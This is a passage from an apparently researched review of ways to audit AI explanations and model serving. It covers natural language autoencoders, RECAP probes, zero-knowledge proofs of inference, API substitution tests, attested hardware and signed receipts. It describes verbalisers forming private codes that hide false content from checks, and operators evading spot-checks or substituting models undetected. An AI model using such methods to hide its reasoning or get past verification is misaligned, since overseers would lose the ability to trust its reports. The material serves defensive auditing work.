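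They also reversed the experiment by training the verbaliser on made-up biographies and giving it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. LIT's accuracy on the six attributes averaged 27 per cent in this case, and was no better, at 24 per cent, when the target had learned the biographies too. Each attribute had no more than ten possible values, so guessing would account for part of both scores.

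These experiments used question-answering tasks and models of about 8 billion parameters. They also did not test NLAs, which learn in a different way.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced NLAs at Anthropic. Training works as follows.

1. Make two copies of the target model. One becomes the verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, and the other becomes the reconstructor, which turns text into an activation.
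2. Run the target on ordinary texts and save the activations from one layer. Ask another model, here Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model might be using at that point to predict the next words. Train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
3. Let the verbaliser describe more activations, and reward it when the reconstructor's version is close to the original. Train the reconstructor at the same time.

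The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which equals 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An explanation can score well without being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs produced many false claims about the input, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were correct more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions in a text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether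 any one claim was true.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that as training continued, descriptions of activations in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Chen limited this increase by training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single reconstruction.

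Some evidence also suggests that NLA descriptions capture information that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended one couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of an earlier activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

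Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself, whereas the text-only comparison had matched LIT. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA would have less room to improve a stronger model's accuracy on the same test.

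Knowing what an activation contains does not explain why the model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. Another model tried to judge from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Its performance did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better NLA designs did not help.

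*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that activation-based tools, including an NLA, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. When an edit changed the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the NLA's output in only 0.6 per cent of cases. An auditor who wants to know whether income caused a refusal would do better to change the income figure and run the model again.

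### Checking descriptions with separate probes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, argues that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence about individual claims. In descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, he replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The test misses some claims that the reconstruction depends on, so 2 per cent is a lower bound.

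In experiments with synthetic texts, Dingeto also found private codes, in which the verbaliser wrote something false that its reconstructor had learned to interpret. A separately trained reconstructor relied on this wording much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little evidence of such codes in Anthropic's NLAs. Scores fell only slightly when they paraphrased the NLAs' descriptions or translated them into French.

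Dingeto's solution is to train the target model so that outsiders can check certain claims with a probe. The method, RECAP, starts with a list of content that the model should keep readable, such as whether particular words occurred in the preceding text. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict this content from the activations, and the model's weights change to minimise

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss,

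where w sets how much the second goal counts. The model therefore learns to store the chosen content in a form that a simple classifier can read. An auditor then trains a fresh probe on the activations and uses it to check what the verbaliser writes.

Dingeto used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the probe separated true claims from false ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four pairs of one true and one false claim, and the true claim scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

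On Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, the AUC was 0.965 for the model trained with RECAP and 0.823 for a control trained without it. The probe therefore ranked the wrong claim higher in 3.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 17.7 per cent for the control. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, but an auditor needs one to decide which claims to reject. At the cut-off Dingeto used, the probe flagged 93 per cent of false claims, and 87 per cent of the claims it flagged were false.

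He also simulated an adversary who replaced true words in a description with false ones, choosing the replacements that lowered the reconstruction score least. The RECAP probe still achieved an AUC of 0.952, while the control fell to 0.508, about chance. The verbaliser itself remained unreliable. Only 44 per cent of the words it reported from the text were there, compared with 6 per cent for the control.

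The method helps only with content chosen in advance. For other words, RECAP's AUC was 0.66, slightly below the control's 0.70. The developer has to build RECAP into training, and the content becomes less readable within a few hundred steps of further training without it. Most experiments used a single training run, and Dingeto did not test a frontier model.

No probe can check a claim about information the activation does not contain. Suppose a verbaliser describes an activation taken halfway through a loan file and mentions a job change that appears only on the last page. The activation cannot contain that fact because the model has not yet read that page. In Dingeto's synthetic tests, the probes correctly returned no verdict on claims of this kind.

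A claim that the model suspects a test is hard to check for another reason. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, and nobody can directly observe what a model suspects. When NLA descriptions indicated that Claude suspected an evaluation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic and found that the descriptions tended to mention evaluation less often. This result supports the descriptions in general but does not confirm any particular one.

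A probe also shows only that information is present. Dingeto's activation patching on Pythia barely changed the model's behaviour, so the readable information may have had little effect on the output.

### What an outside party needs

Anyone can run the basic hint test on a service that returns its raw reasoning. Estimating an acknowledgement rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes up to about 385 cases in which the model followed the hint. If the model follows 30 per cent of hints, the tester needs about 1,300 questions, each asked with and without the hint. Testing hints that arrive through tools also requires control over what the tools return, which a developer who builds a product on the model has but a bank's customer does not.

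Tests of verbalisers generally need the model's activations. An outsider with only the descriptions and the input texts can check for false statements about the input and test whether another model could have written the same description from the text alone. Fitting a probe or repeating the experiments with invented people requires the activations. RECAP requires an operator willing to change how it trains the model.

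Anthropic has released its NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can run such tests on those models. For Claude, they would have to rely on activations that Anthropic supplies. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so describing every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. An operator that publishes NLA descriptions of a long transcript therefore has to choose which positions to include.

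## Cryptographic proofs that an explanation was computed as declared

Most tests of faithfulness need the model's weights or activations, which operators rarely share. Cryptography lets an operator prove that it ran a declared calculation on its weights without revealing them, though it can't replace those tests. The operator uses a commitment to fix the weights in advance and a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the calculation correctly on those weights.

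### Commitments

To commit to its model, the bank computes a short string from the model's weights and some random numbers, and publishes the string before anyone applies for a loan. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the weights from the string, and binding, meaning the bank cannot later find different weights that produce the same string.

A toy example shows how a commitment can help an applicant check a score. To commit to a number w, the bank picks a random number r, calculates 2ʷ × 3ʳ, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose its model gives 2 points for each unit of income and 1 point for each year in the current job, so its weights are 2 and 1. For the first weight, the bank picks r = 4 and publishes 2, the remainder of 2² × 3⁴ = 324. For the second, it picks r = 3 and publishes 8, the remainder of 2¹ × 3³ = 54.

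The applicant has 3 units of income and 1 year in her job, so her score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The bank sends her the score and its random numbers combined in the same way, 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15. From the published commitments she calculates 2³ × 8¹ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. From the bank's message she calculates 2⁷ × 3¹⁵, which also leaves 18, so the score is right. If the bank had claimed a score of 8 and sent the same 15, her second calculation would have left 13 instead of 18.

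The check works because multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them. With numbers this small, a cheating bank could find other values that fit by trial and error, so real systems use numbers too large for that search to be practical. The applicant learns nothing about the two weights beyond what her score already reveals.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

This shortcut only works for adding hidden numbers and multiplying them by known ones. A neural network also multiplies hidden numbers together and applies non-linear functions, so the bank needs a more general kind of proof. The party that makes the proof is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

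- Completeness: an honest prover can always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of passing off a false statement.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Many modern systems achieve this in roughly the following way.

1. The prover rewrites the calculation as a long list of small equations, such as a × b = c, in whole numbers modulo a large prime.
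2. It commits to all the intermediate values.
3. It combines the small equations into one equation between polynomials, which holds everywhere only if every small equation holds.
4. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover shows that the two sides are equal there.

Checking the equation at one random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the prime is close to 2²⁵⁴, a false equation passes with a probability below one in 10⁷⁰. Random masking values keep the weights hidden. The prover can also derive the random point from a hash of its own commitments, which avoids exchanging messages.

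Such a proof is quick to check but slow to make, because the prover does cryptographic work for every small equation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more.

### How ExpProof works

Yadav and colleagues used these tools on LIME in their system, ExpProof. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes the model's architecture, its LIME settings, and commitments to the model's weights and to a secret random number. Each application then goes through five steps.

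1. The customer sends her application and a random number of her own.
2. The bank adds the two random numbers and feeds the sum into a hash function. The outputs determine the artificial applications near hers.
3. The bank runs the model on her application and on all the artificial ones, and fits LIME's linear model to the results.
4. It sends her the decision, the leading features and a proof.
5. She checks the proof against the published commitments.

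LIME's explanation can change with the random sample it uses, so whoever controls the random numbers could influence the explanation. The bank commits to its number before it sees hers, and she picks hers without knowing the bank's, so neither can steer the result. The bank therefore can't try many seeds and report the run it likes best. If it could claim a technical fault and ask her for a new number, it would regain some of that choice.

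The proof covers the whole procedure. It shows that the weights match the commitment, that the hash function produced the samples, and that the committed model produced the decision and the results for the samples. It also shows that the bank weighted the samples and fitted the linear model correctly, and that it reported the features with the largest coefficients. Exponential functions are hard to express as small equations, so the proof compares the kernel weights with a table of precomputed values.

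The protocol also lets the bank commit to its LIME settings instead of publishing them. Customers would then know that everyone got the same kernel width, but not what it was. In either case, the bank can try many widths beforehand and keep the one that gives the most convenient explanations overall.

### Checking the fit without repeating it

The linear fit is an optimisation problem. For n samples, LIME looks for the coefficients w with the lowest loss,

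P(w) = (sum of weighted squared errors) / 2n + α · Σ|wⱼ|,

where α sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the explanation short. Repeating the search inside the proof would be expensive. Yadav and colleagues instead have the bank prove that the fit it already has is close to the best one.

The proof uses a second problem, called the dual. Every permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the loss. The bank supplies one such solution, and the proof checks that the duality gap, the difference between the loss of the bank's fit and this bound, is at most a set amount, ε. If so, the fit's loss is within ε of the lowest possible loss.

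For a single sample in which the feature is 1 and the score is 3, with α = 1, the loss is P(w) = ½(3 − w)² + |w|. The dual gives the lower bound D(v) = −½v² − 3v for any v between −1 and 1. At v = −1 the bound is 2.5. A coefficient of 2 has a loss of 2.5, so no coefficient has a lower loss. If the bank reports a coefficient of 0 to hide the feature, the loss is 4.5. No permitted v raises the bound above 2.5, so the gap is at least 2 and the proof fails unless ε is at least 2.

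Even with ε = 0.02, the bank could report any coefficient from 1.8 to 2.2. That may be enough to change which of two features ranks higher when their coefficients are nearly equal, and the bank has more freedom when features are strongly correlated. ExpProof therefore makes ε part of the public configuration, and customers have as much reason to care about it as about the kernel width.

### What the proofs cost

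Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features each. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 hidden units, and their random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 artificial neighbours and reported five features. They generated the proofs on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. The table gives the average computing resources required for the version of LIME they recommend.

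| Method and model | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| LIME, random forest | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| BorderLIME, neural network | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| BorderLIME, random forest | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

For neural networks, proofs for other versions of LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and were up to about 13 KB in size. A bank could accept that delay for a loan decision, which seldom has to arrive within seconds.

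The recommended version drops the kernel, so every neighbour counts equally and there is no kernel width to set. The spread of the samples, which the bank must also declare, then determines how local the explanation is. In the versions with a kernel, Yadav and colleagues set the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which they call LIME's default. This differs from both defaults that other researchers give.

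BorderLIME deals with applicants who are far from the bank's cut-off. If the model refuses all 300 neighbours, LIME has no contrast to explain. BorderLIME moves away from the application in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. Its explanations matched the model as well as ordinary LIME's, and sometimes better. But they describe the model's behaviour near that point, which may be some distance from the real applicant.

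The proof system works only with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues rounded the neural networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent. The bank has to use the rounded model for its real decisions too, or the proof will apply to a slightly different model from the one making them.

### What ExpProof settles

A valid proof almost completely settles whether the bank computed the explanation as declared. It shows that the bank ran its declared version of LIME, with the settings it had fixed in advance, on samples it did not choose.

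The proofs show which model made the decisions only if the people the bank accepts get them too. The nightclub that turns away disguised visitors over 60, for example, could commit to a simpler model that refuses everyone in disguise, send valid proofs to the older visitors, and let younger visitors in disguise enter without a proof. Every proof would be correct, but the committed model would not be deciding who gets in. ExpProof's protocol calls for a proof with every decision, which would expose the club. A bank that attached proofs only to its refusal letters could do the same as the club.

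These proofs don't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can still train a discriminatory model to give innocuous explanations, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards them. As a defence, they suggest a zero-knowledge proof of training. This could show that the bank used the declared objective, but not how many other models it had trained the same way and discarded.

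The proof also does not make LIME more accurate. Yadav and colleagues measured how often the linear explanation and the model agreed on 1,000 points near each application, but ExpProof does not prove that score to the customer, so a customer can receive a valid proof of a poor explanation. A bank could in principle prove the score too, but this would require many more model evaluations.

### Proofs of a language model's output

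Based on the sizes Yadav and colleagues report, each of their neural networks has fewer than 1,000 weights, while TinyLlama, a small open language model, has 1.1 billion. For models of TinyLlama's size, researchers have concentrated on the simpler task of proving that the model produced a particular answer. Four papers from 2026 do this in very different ways.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of a model's run. Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them. A proof needs one correct result for each step, so Sable uses a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. The proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choice of words, which follows a seed that depends on a number from the client.

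Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, and therefore intends the system for open-weight models. Published weights also let anyone compute the commitment and confirm that it belongs to the advertised model. For a closed model, only someone with access to the weights can do this.

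Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the model's top choice after a given text.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the work of proving by covering only part of each run. The operator divides the run into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary between them. The operator then has to prove a randomly chosen set of chunks. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the proof to the prompt and the answer.

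The weakness is that the draw may miss a false chunk. In their largest test, on Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong drew 3 of the 161 remaining chunks, which gave them a 1.9 per cent chance of finding a single false one. The draw also has to come from outside, because an operator that derives it from its own commitments can alter the false chunk slightly and try again until the draw misses it. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

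Anchuri and colleagues spot-check the run instead of fully proving any part of it. The operator commits to the model's weights and to all the activations from the run. The verifier picks one number in the output and follows a random path back to the input, one neuron per layer. At each step, the operator reveals the activations and weights that feed into the chosen neuron, and the verifier recalculates its value.

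This works well against an operator who runs a cheaper model, because different models usually have different activations along the whole path. The researchers could tell the chat version of Llama-2-7B from its base version, and none of about 3.5 million paths through forged activations came close to passing. But if an operator alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

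In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) also have the operator commit to the model's hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer. The verifier then recalculates selected values, concentrating on the layers where tampering is most likely to change the answer. An operator who knew which layers would be checked could safely tamper with the others, so the verifier makes some of its choices at random after the operator has committed. Baser and colleagues state that the method does not prove the whole run correct.

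| System and model | Time to prove or commit | What a successful check establishes | Is the checked model the one served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | The integer model produced the whole reply | Only if the operator serves the integer version |
| Lim and Yong, TinyLlama, all chunks | 1,256 s for up to 8 tokens | Every step satisfies the proof's equations, which allow small errors in some layers | Only if the operator serves the rounded version |
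| Lim and Yong, Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 chunks | 1,259 s for up to 8 tokens | The same, for those five chunks only | Only if the operator serves the rounded version |
| Anchuri and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms to commit | The operator probably did not swap in a model that behaves differently | Yes, within a rounding tolerance |
| Baser and colleagues, LLaMA2-13B | 98.6 ms | No violation in the sampled layers; the method caught 96% of test attacks | Yes, within a rounding tolerance |

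The machines and text lengths differ, so the times give only a rough comparison. In a closer comparison by Anchuri and colleagues, the earlier system zkLLM, which proves the complete calculation, took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model on the computer they used for their own method.

The times also exclude the run itself. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong took 13.5 hours to generate the record of the calculation. They used test parameters that would not be secure in a real service, and their proofs are not zero-knowledge. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to deploy the protocol.

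The last column of the table matters because an operator might serve the ordinary model but prove the whole-number version. The proof would then cover a different model from the one in use. The two versions are similar but don't always produce the same output. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice of next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection. Lim and Yong found about 85 per cent for TinyLlama. When both versions of TinyLlama wrote eight tokens in response to 16 short prompts, only 31 per cent of the continuations were identical.

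The two spot-checking methods avoid this problem by accepting small numerical differences, but this tolerance creates another risk. Lim and Yong cite Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer, all within the tolerance, could steer the final output.

### From one answer to one explanation

If LIME explains an answer using 300 altered versions of the text, the number used in the ExpProof tests, the operator has to prove 300 runs of the model.

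Lim and Yong report that proving all 47 chunks of a TinyLlama run took 1,256 seconds, so 300 complete proofs would take about 105 hours. They also report a proof with a limit of eight tokens that took 94.8 seconds, which would put 300 proofs at 7.9 hours, but that proof probably covered only a small part of the run. They do not state how many chunks it included. With a limit of 16 tokens, the time rose to 99.0 seconds, the same time they give elsewhere for a 16-token proof of four of the 47 chunks.

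Batching reduces these times. Most of the work in Lim and Yong's system depends on the model's weights rather than the length of the text, so several short prompts can share a proof. They proved 12 prompts together in 181.9 seconds. The following estimates scale the published rates to 300 runs and exclude the time needed to run the model and fit the explanation.

| System | What each proof covers | Estimated time for 300 runs |
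|---|---|---|
| Lim and Yong, TinyLlama | One prompt, probably 4 of 47 chunks | 7.9 hours |
| Lim and Yong, TinyLlama | Twelve prompts, 4 of 47 chunks | 1.3 hours |
| Lim and Yong, TinyLlama | One prompt, all chunks | 105 hours |
| Solberg, Qwen2.5-32B | One text of 4,096 tokens | 7.7 hours |
| Solberg, Qwen2.5-32B | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 5.3 hours |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | Texts of 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 46 minutes |

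The TinyLlama figures therefore make the gap look wider than it is. Eight tokens are too few for even a one-sentence summary of a loan application, whereas 4,096 could hold a substantial file. Solberg's complete proofs cost 6.4 cents each at public GPU prices, or about $19 for 300. Proving every chatbot reply would be too slow and expensive, but an auditor could afford to have a sample of disputed decisions proved.

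FlashProve's single-token check also suits LIME. If the model answers "approve" or "refuse", the linear fit needs only one token per altered text.

However, explanations make some of these systems' weaknesses worse. At 300 separate Sable proofs per explanation, a closed model would reach Solberg's estimate of 20,000 proofs after about 67 explanations. Sharing a proof among altered texts can also distort the comparison between them. In Lim and Yong's system, a prompt that comes second or later in a batch can get a different answer than it would alone, because the model treats its words as coming later in a longer text. LIME might then attribute the effect of a prompt's place in the batch to a missing word.

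Partial proofs suit LIME better than they suit single answers, because an operator may have to falsify many runs to change the leading reason. Suppose the operator falsifies one chunk in each of ten runs, and the verifier draws two of TinyLlama's 45 candidate chunks separately for each run. The verifier then has about a 37 per cent chance of catching at least one false chunk. With 100 falsified runs, the chance is 99 per cent. If 12 runs share a proof, they also share a draw, so the verifier has fewer chances to catch a false chunk.

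### Proving other kinds of explanation

These language-model systems prove or spot-check that a model turned a prompt into an answer, but none of them proves an interpretability output. ExpProof proves that an explanation was computed as declared, though only for very small models. How much work remains depends on the kind of explanation.

A chain of thought needs the least additional proof because it is already part of the output. A Sable proof of the whole reply would show that the committed model generated the raw reasoning before the answer, but the operator would have to reveal the raw text. To show only a summary, the operator would need a zero-knowledge proof that a declared summariser produced it from the hidden reasoning. Neither proof would show whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

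A probe adds little computation, often just a weighted sum of activations. Lim and Yong already have the operator commit to the activations after each of the model's main processing steps, where researchers often apply probes. The operator could extend the proof to the probe's result. An outsider would then know that the operator had applied the declared probe to the right activations, but would still need separate evidence that the probe detects what it is labeled as detecting.

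Activation patching is harder to fit into these systems. A valid proof normally requires each chunk to start from the activations the previous chunk ended with, and patching deliberately breaks that rule. The proof would have to permit one declared replacement and no others. The operator could reuse its proofs for the chunks before the patch, since the replacement does not affect them.

For an activation verbaliser, the operator would have to prove a run of the target model and a run of the verbaliser, and show that the activation passed between them unchanged. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce descriptions of about 500 tokens, well within the length that Sable can prove. But Sable proves what a model does with a text prompt, so someone would have to adapt it to accept an activation as input. The proof would show that the verbaliser produced the description, but the description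 could still be wrong, for example by naming a source that the original text never mentioned.

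## Logs, attested hardware and re-running the explanation

Complete cryptographic proofs are still slow for large language models, but an operator can offer evidence that takes less computation to produce. It can run the model on secure hardware, sign records of what the model did, or log enough for an auditor to repeat the calculation. These methods mainly help establish which model ran and whether it ran correctly. Tests of commercial services show that customers have reason to ask for such evidence.

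### Do services run the models they advertise?

Many companies sell access to language models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. If a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and compare its answers with the API's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*.

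1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect around ten answers to each from the API, and as many from the published weights with the same settings.
2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token or character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sources. It equals the average count within the first source, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.
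4. Calculate the same distance many times between two batches that both come from the published weights. Flag the API if its distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

Suppose the published model returns "the loan is refused" and "the loan is declined", while the API returns "your loan was refused" and "your loan was declined". Two answers from the same source match at three word positions, and answers from different sources match at 1.5 on average. The distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. For two copies of the same model, the distance would average zero.

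In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. An endpoint can differ even if the company hasn't swapped the model, because the company may have quantised the weights (stored them at lower precision to save money), watermarked the text or implemented a setting wrongly. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The results are now two years old and are a poor guide to what these companies serve today.

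Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer proprietary models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually different from that model's.

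Errors in the tool are unlikely to explain so many mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. But the closest match may not be the model that is actually running. Two services' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, whereas the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own reference. These distances are better evidence that the services were not running ordinary GPT-5 than that they were running GLM-4-9B.

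A correct match can also be misleading. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, but through those services the model answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

### Occasional substitution

An operator is harder to catch if it uses a cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantised copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the equality test flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service. An operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

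Mei, Tian and colleagues (*API-TAIL*, 2026) look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. They first adjust for temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because honest providers choose different values. They then count the answers that remain very unlikely and compare the count with what 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups of the model produce. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9 per cent of trials. The equality test, calibrated on the same legitimate set-ups, detected nothing in the two settings where Mei and colleagues compared the two tests.

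The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the advertised Qwen model. When it came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, API-TAIL detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them answered by the substitute. Quantisation can be just as hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that whether a test can detect it depends on the model and the test questions.

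API-TAIL requires the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders do not have if the model is closed. All these tests also evaluate a batch of answers. Even if an auditor proved that the bank used a cheaper model for a tenth of its applicants, the woman whose loan it refused would not know whether she was one of them. She could find out only if someone had created evidence when the model processed her file.

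### What secure hardware signs

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates the software inside it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips include one. A TEE can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The bank could use a TEE as follows.

1. The bank loads its serving software into the TEE. The processor computes a hash of the software, a short string that changes if any part of the software changes.
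2. The software loads the model's weights and hashes them too.
3. An auditor sends a random number. The chip signs the number and both hashes with a key that the auditor can trace to the manufacturer. The random number stops the bank from reusing an old attestation.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

The auditor needs a trustworthy source for the expected hashes. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software, so that outsiders can inspect the code and compute its hash themselves. Anyone can also compute the hash of open weights. With a closed model, an outsider can use the hash only to check that the weights are the same as on another occasion, such as the day an auditor examined them.

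The attestation also has to cover each answer, or the bank could attest one server and send the applicant's file to another. The software inside the TEE can solve this by creating its own signing key, having the chip attest that key, and signing every answer with it.

Attestation adds little computing time compared with a cryptographic proof. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without the TEE. The TEE reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 per cent with one request at a time. If the bank also ran LIME inside the TEE, the 300 altered texts would take only slightly longer than usual to process, and the attestation could cover the explanation as well as the answer.

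In exchange, the outside party has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for cryptographic proofs of ordinary API answers, the manufacturer must protect its master keys and write sound firmware, and the chip must resist attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour. Song also notes that the hardware approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

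### Steering that leaves the weights unchanged

A hash of the weights is not enough, because the operator can change a model's answers while it runs. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes how. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the operator's software can raise or lower these before it picks one:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λs),

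where s is a score that the operator gives to each token and λ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the bank's model gives "approve" a probability of 60 per cent and "refuse" 40 per cent, and the software multiplies the figure for "refuse" by three. The ratio becomes 60 to 120, so the bank now refuses two-thirds of the time. If it runs LIME on the unsteered model, the explanation describes a model that would usually have approved the loan. The operator could also steer by changing activations, adding hidden instructions or choosing which documents the model sees.

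Camargo proves that nobody can tell from answers alone where such behaviour comes from. An operator can turn the original probabilities P into exactly any others, Q, by setting s = log(Q/P)/λ, provided that Q gives no probability to any token that P rules out. A different model with no steering could also produce Q. The same ambiguity affected API-TAIL, which flagged one endpoint in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones, although that provider openly adds its own instructions to every prompt.

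Camargo therefore proposes a single signature covering the time and separate hashes of the weights, the inference policy (the rules that steer or filter the output), the sampler settings and the serving code. A fuller list for each deployment would also include the hidden instructions, the retrieval system and any changes to activations. Auditors could then check whether any of these had changed between their evaluation and the decision about the applicant. The proposal is conceptual, and Camargo does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its models.

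An attested policy can still be unfair, as Camargo acknowledges. A hash also covers only the program, not the data the program reads later. If the bank's policy looks up each applicant's postcode in an outside table, the bank can edit the table without changing the hash. The list would have to include the table, or the bank would have to log each value the policy looked up.

### Signed requests and responses

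*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes simpler evidence that needs no special hardware. The service hashes the customer's request and its own response, and signs the two hashes together. The customer can include a random number in the request to help detect a reused signature. If the answer arrives in pieces, each new hash also depends on all the earlier pieces, so nobody can delete or reorder pieces unnoticed. A trusted intermediary that rewrites the request or the answer adds its own signed receipt. Guan has built a prototype and tested it locally.

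The signature proves that the signer linked this response to this request. Guan states that it does not prove that the response is true, that there were no hidden instructions, or that the service used particular weights. A dishonest operator can sign a false explanation or an edited transcript as easily as a genuine one, so Song dismisses such receipts as statements by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

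Signatures are still useful in a dispute. If the bank signs a letter giving income as the reason and later tells a court that the reason was debt, the applicant can prove that the bank changed its account. Customers who pool their letters to look for contradictions could also show that each letter was authentic. But if the bank always gives the same false reason, nobody can tell from the signatures that it is false.

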